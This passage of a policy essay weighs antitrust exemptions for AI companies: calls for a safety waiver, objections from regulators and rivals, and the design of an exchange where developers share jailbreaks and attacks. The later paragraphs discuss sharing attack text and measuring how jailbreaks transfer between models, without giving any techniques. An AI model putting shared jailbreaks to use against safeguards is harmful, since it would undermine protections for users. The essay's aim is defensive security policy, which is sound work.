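Many people worry more that legal protection will help AI companies avoid scrutiny. The dispute became prominent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that the chair, Ferguson, said, as his personal opinion, that everyone should be deeply suspicious of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought established companies could use the combination to keep challengers out.

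Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI developer Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety. Former antitrust chiefs Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter also saw no need for special treatment. The request may have grown since then. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes approaches to Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

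Antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were asked about coordinating the release of new capabilities. Most rejected a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that the antitrust agencies are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case in which engineers had defended a ban on competitive bidding as a way to protect the public. On that view, making the world safer would not exempt a joint delay from antitrust law.

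These objections apply much less to sharing attacks. Companies can exchange jailbreaks and measure transfer without agreeing on when to release anything. Kanter himself said that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on security. Supporters should keep requests to share attacks separate from requests to coordinate a slowdown, because suspicion of a slowdown could delay even simple guidance on technical data.

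Sharing can still end up limited to incumbents. Suppose the largest companies warn one another about new attacks within hours, while a smaller developer learns of them a month later from the news. The smaller developer's system stays vulnerable longer, and the members' salespeople can truthfully tell customers that it is less secure. An exchange can reduce this risk with published entry criteria, fees that small companies can afford, and prompt warnings to non-members whose systems are affected. A strict security requirement may be justified for access to the text of attacks, but a developer can receive a warning about its own system without access to the whole collection.

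Legal protection for sharing could also shield negligent companies. If a company could keep any document out of court by first sending it to the exchange, it would have an incentive to send everything. The law can prevent this by protecting only the communication. A company would not face a lawsuit for warning a rival, but courts and regulators could still examine its test records and its failure to repair a weakness. This would leave companies with some of the fear that discourages sharing, but that seems acceptable because people harmed by a neglected weakness need a way to prove what the company knew.
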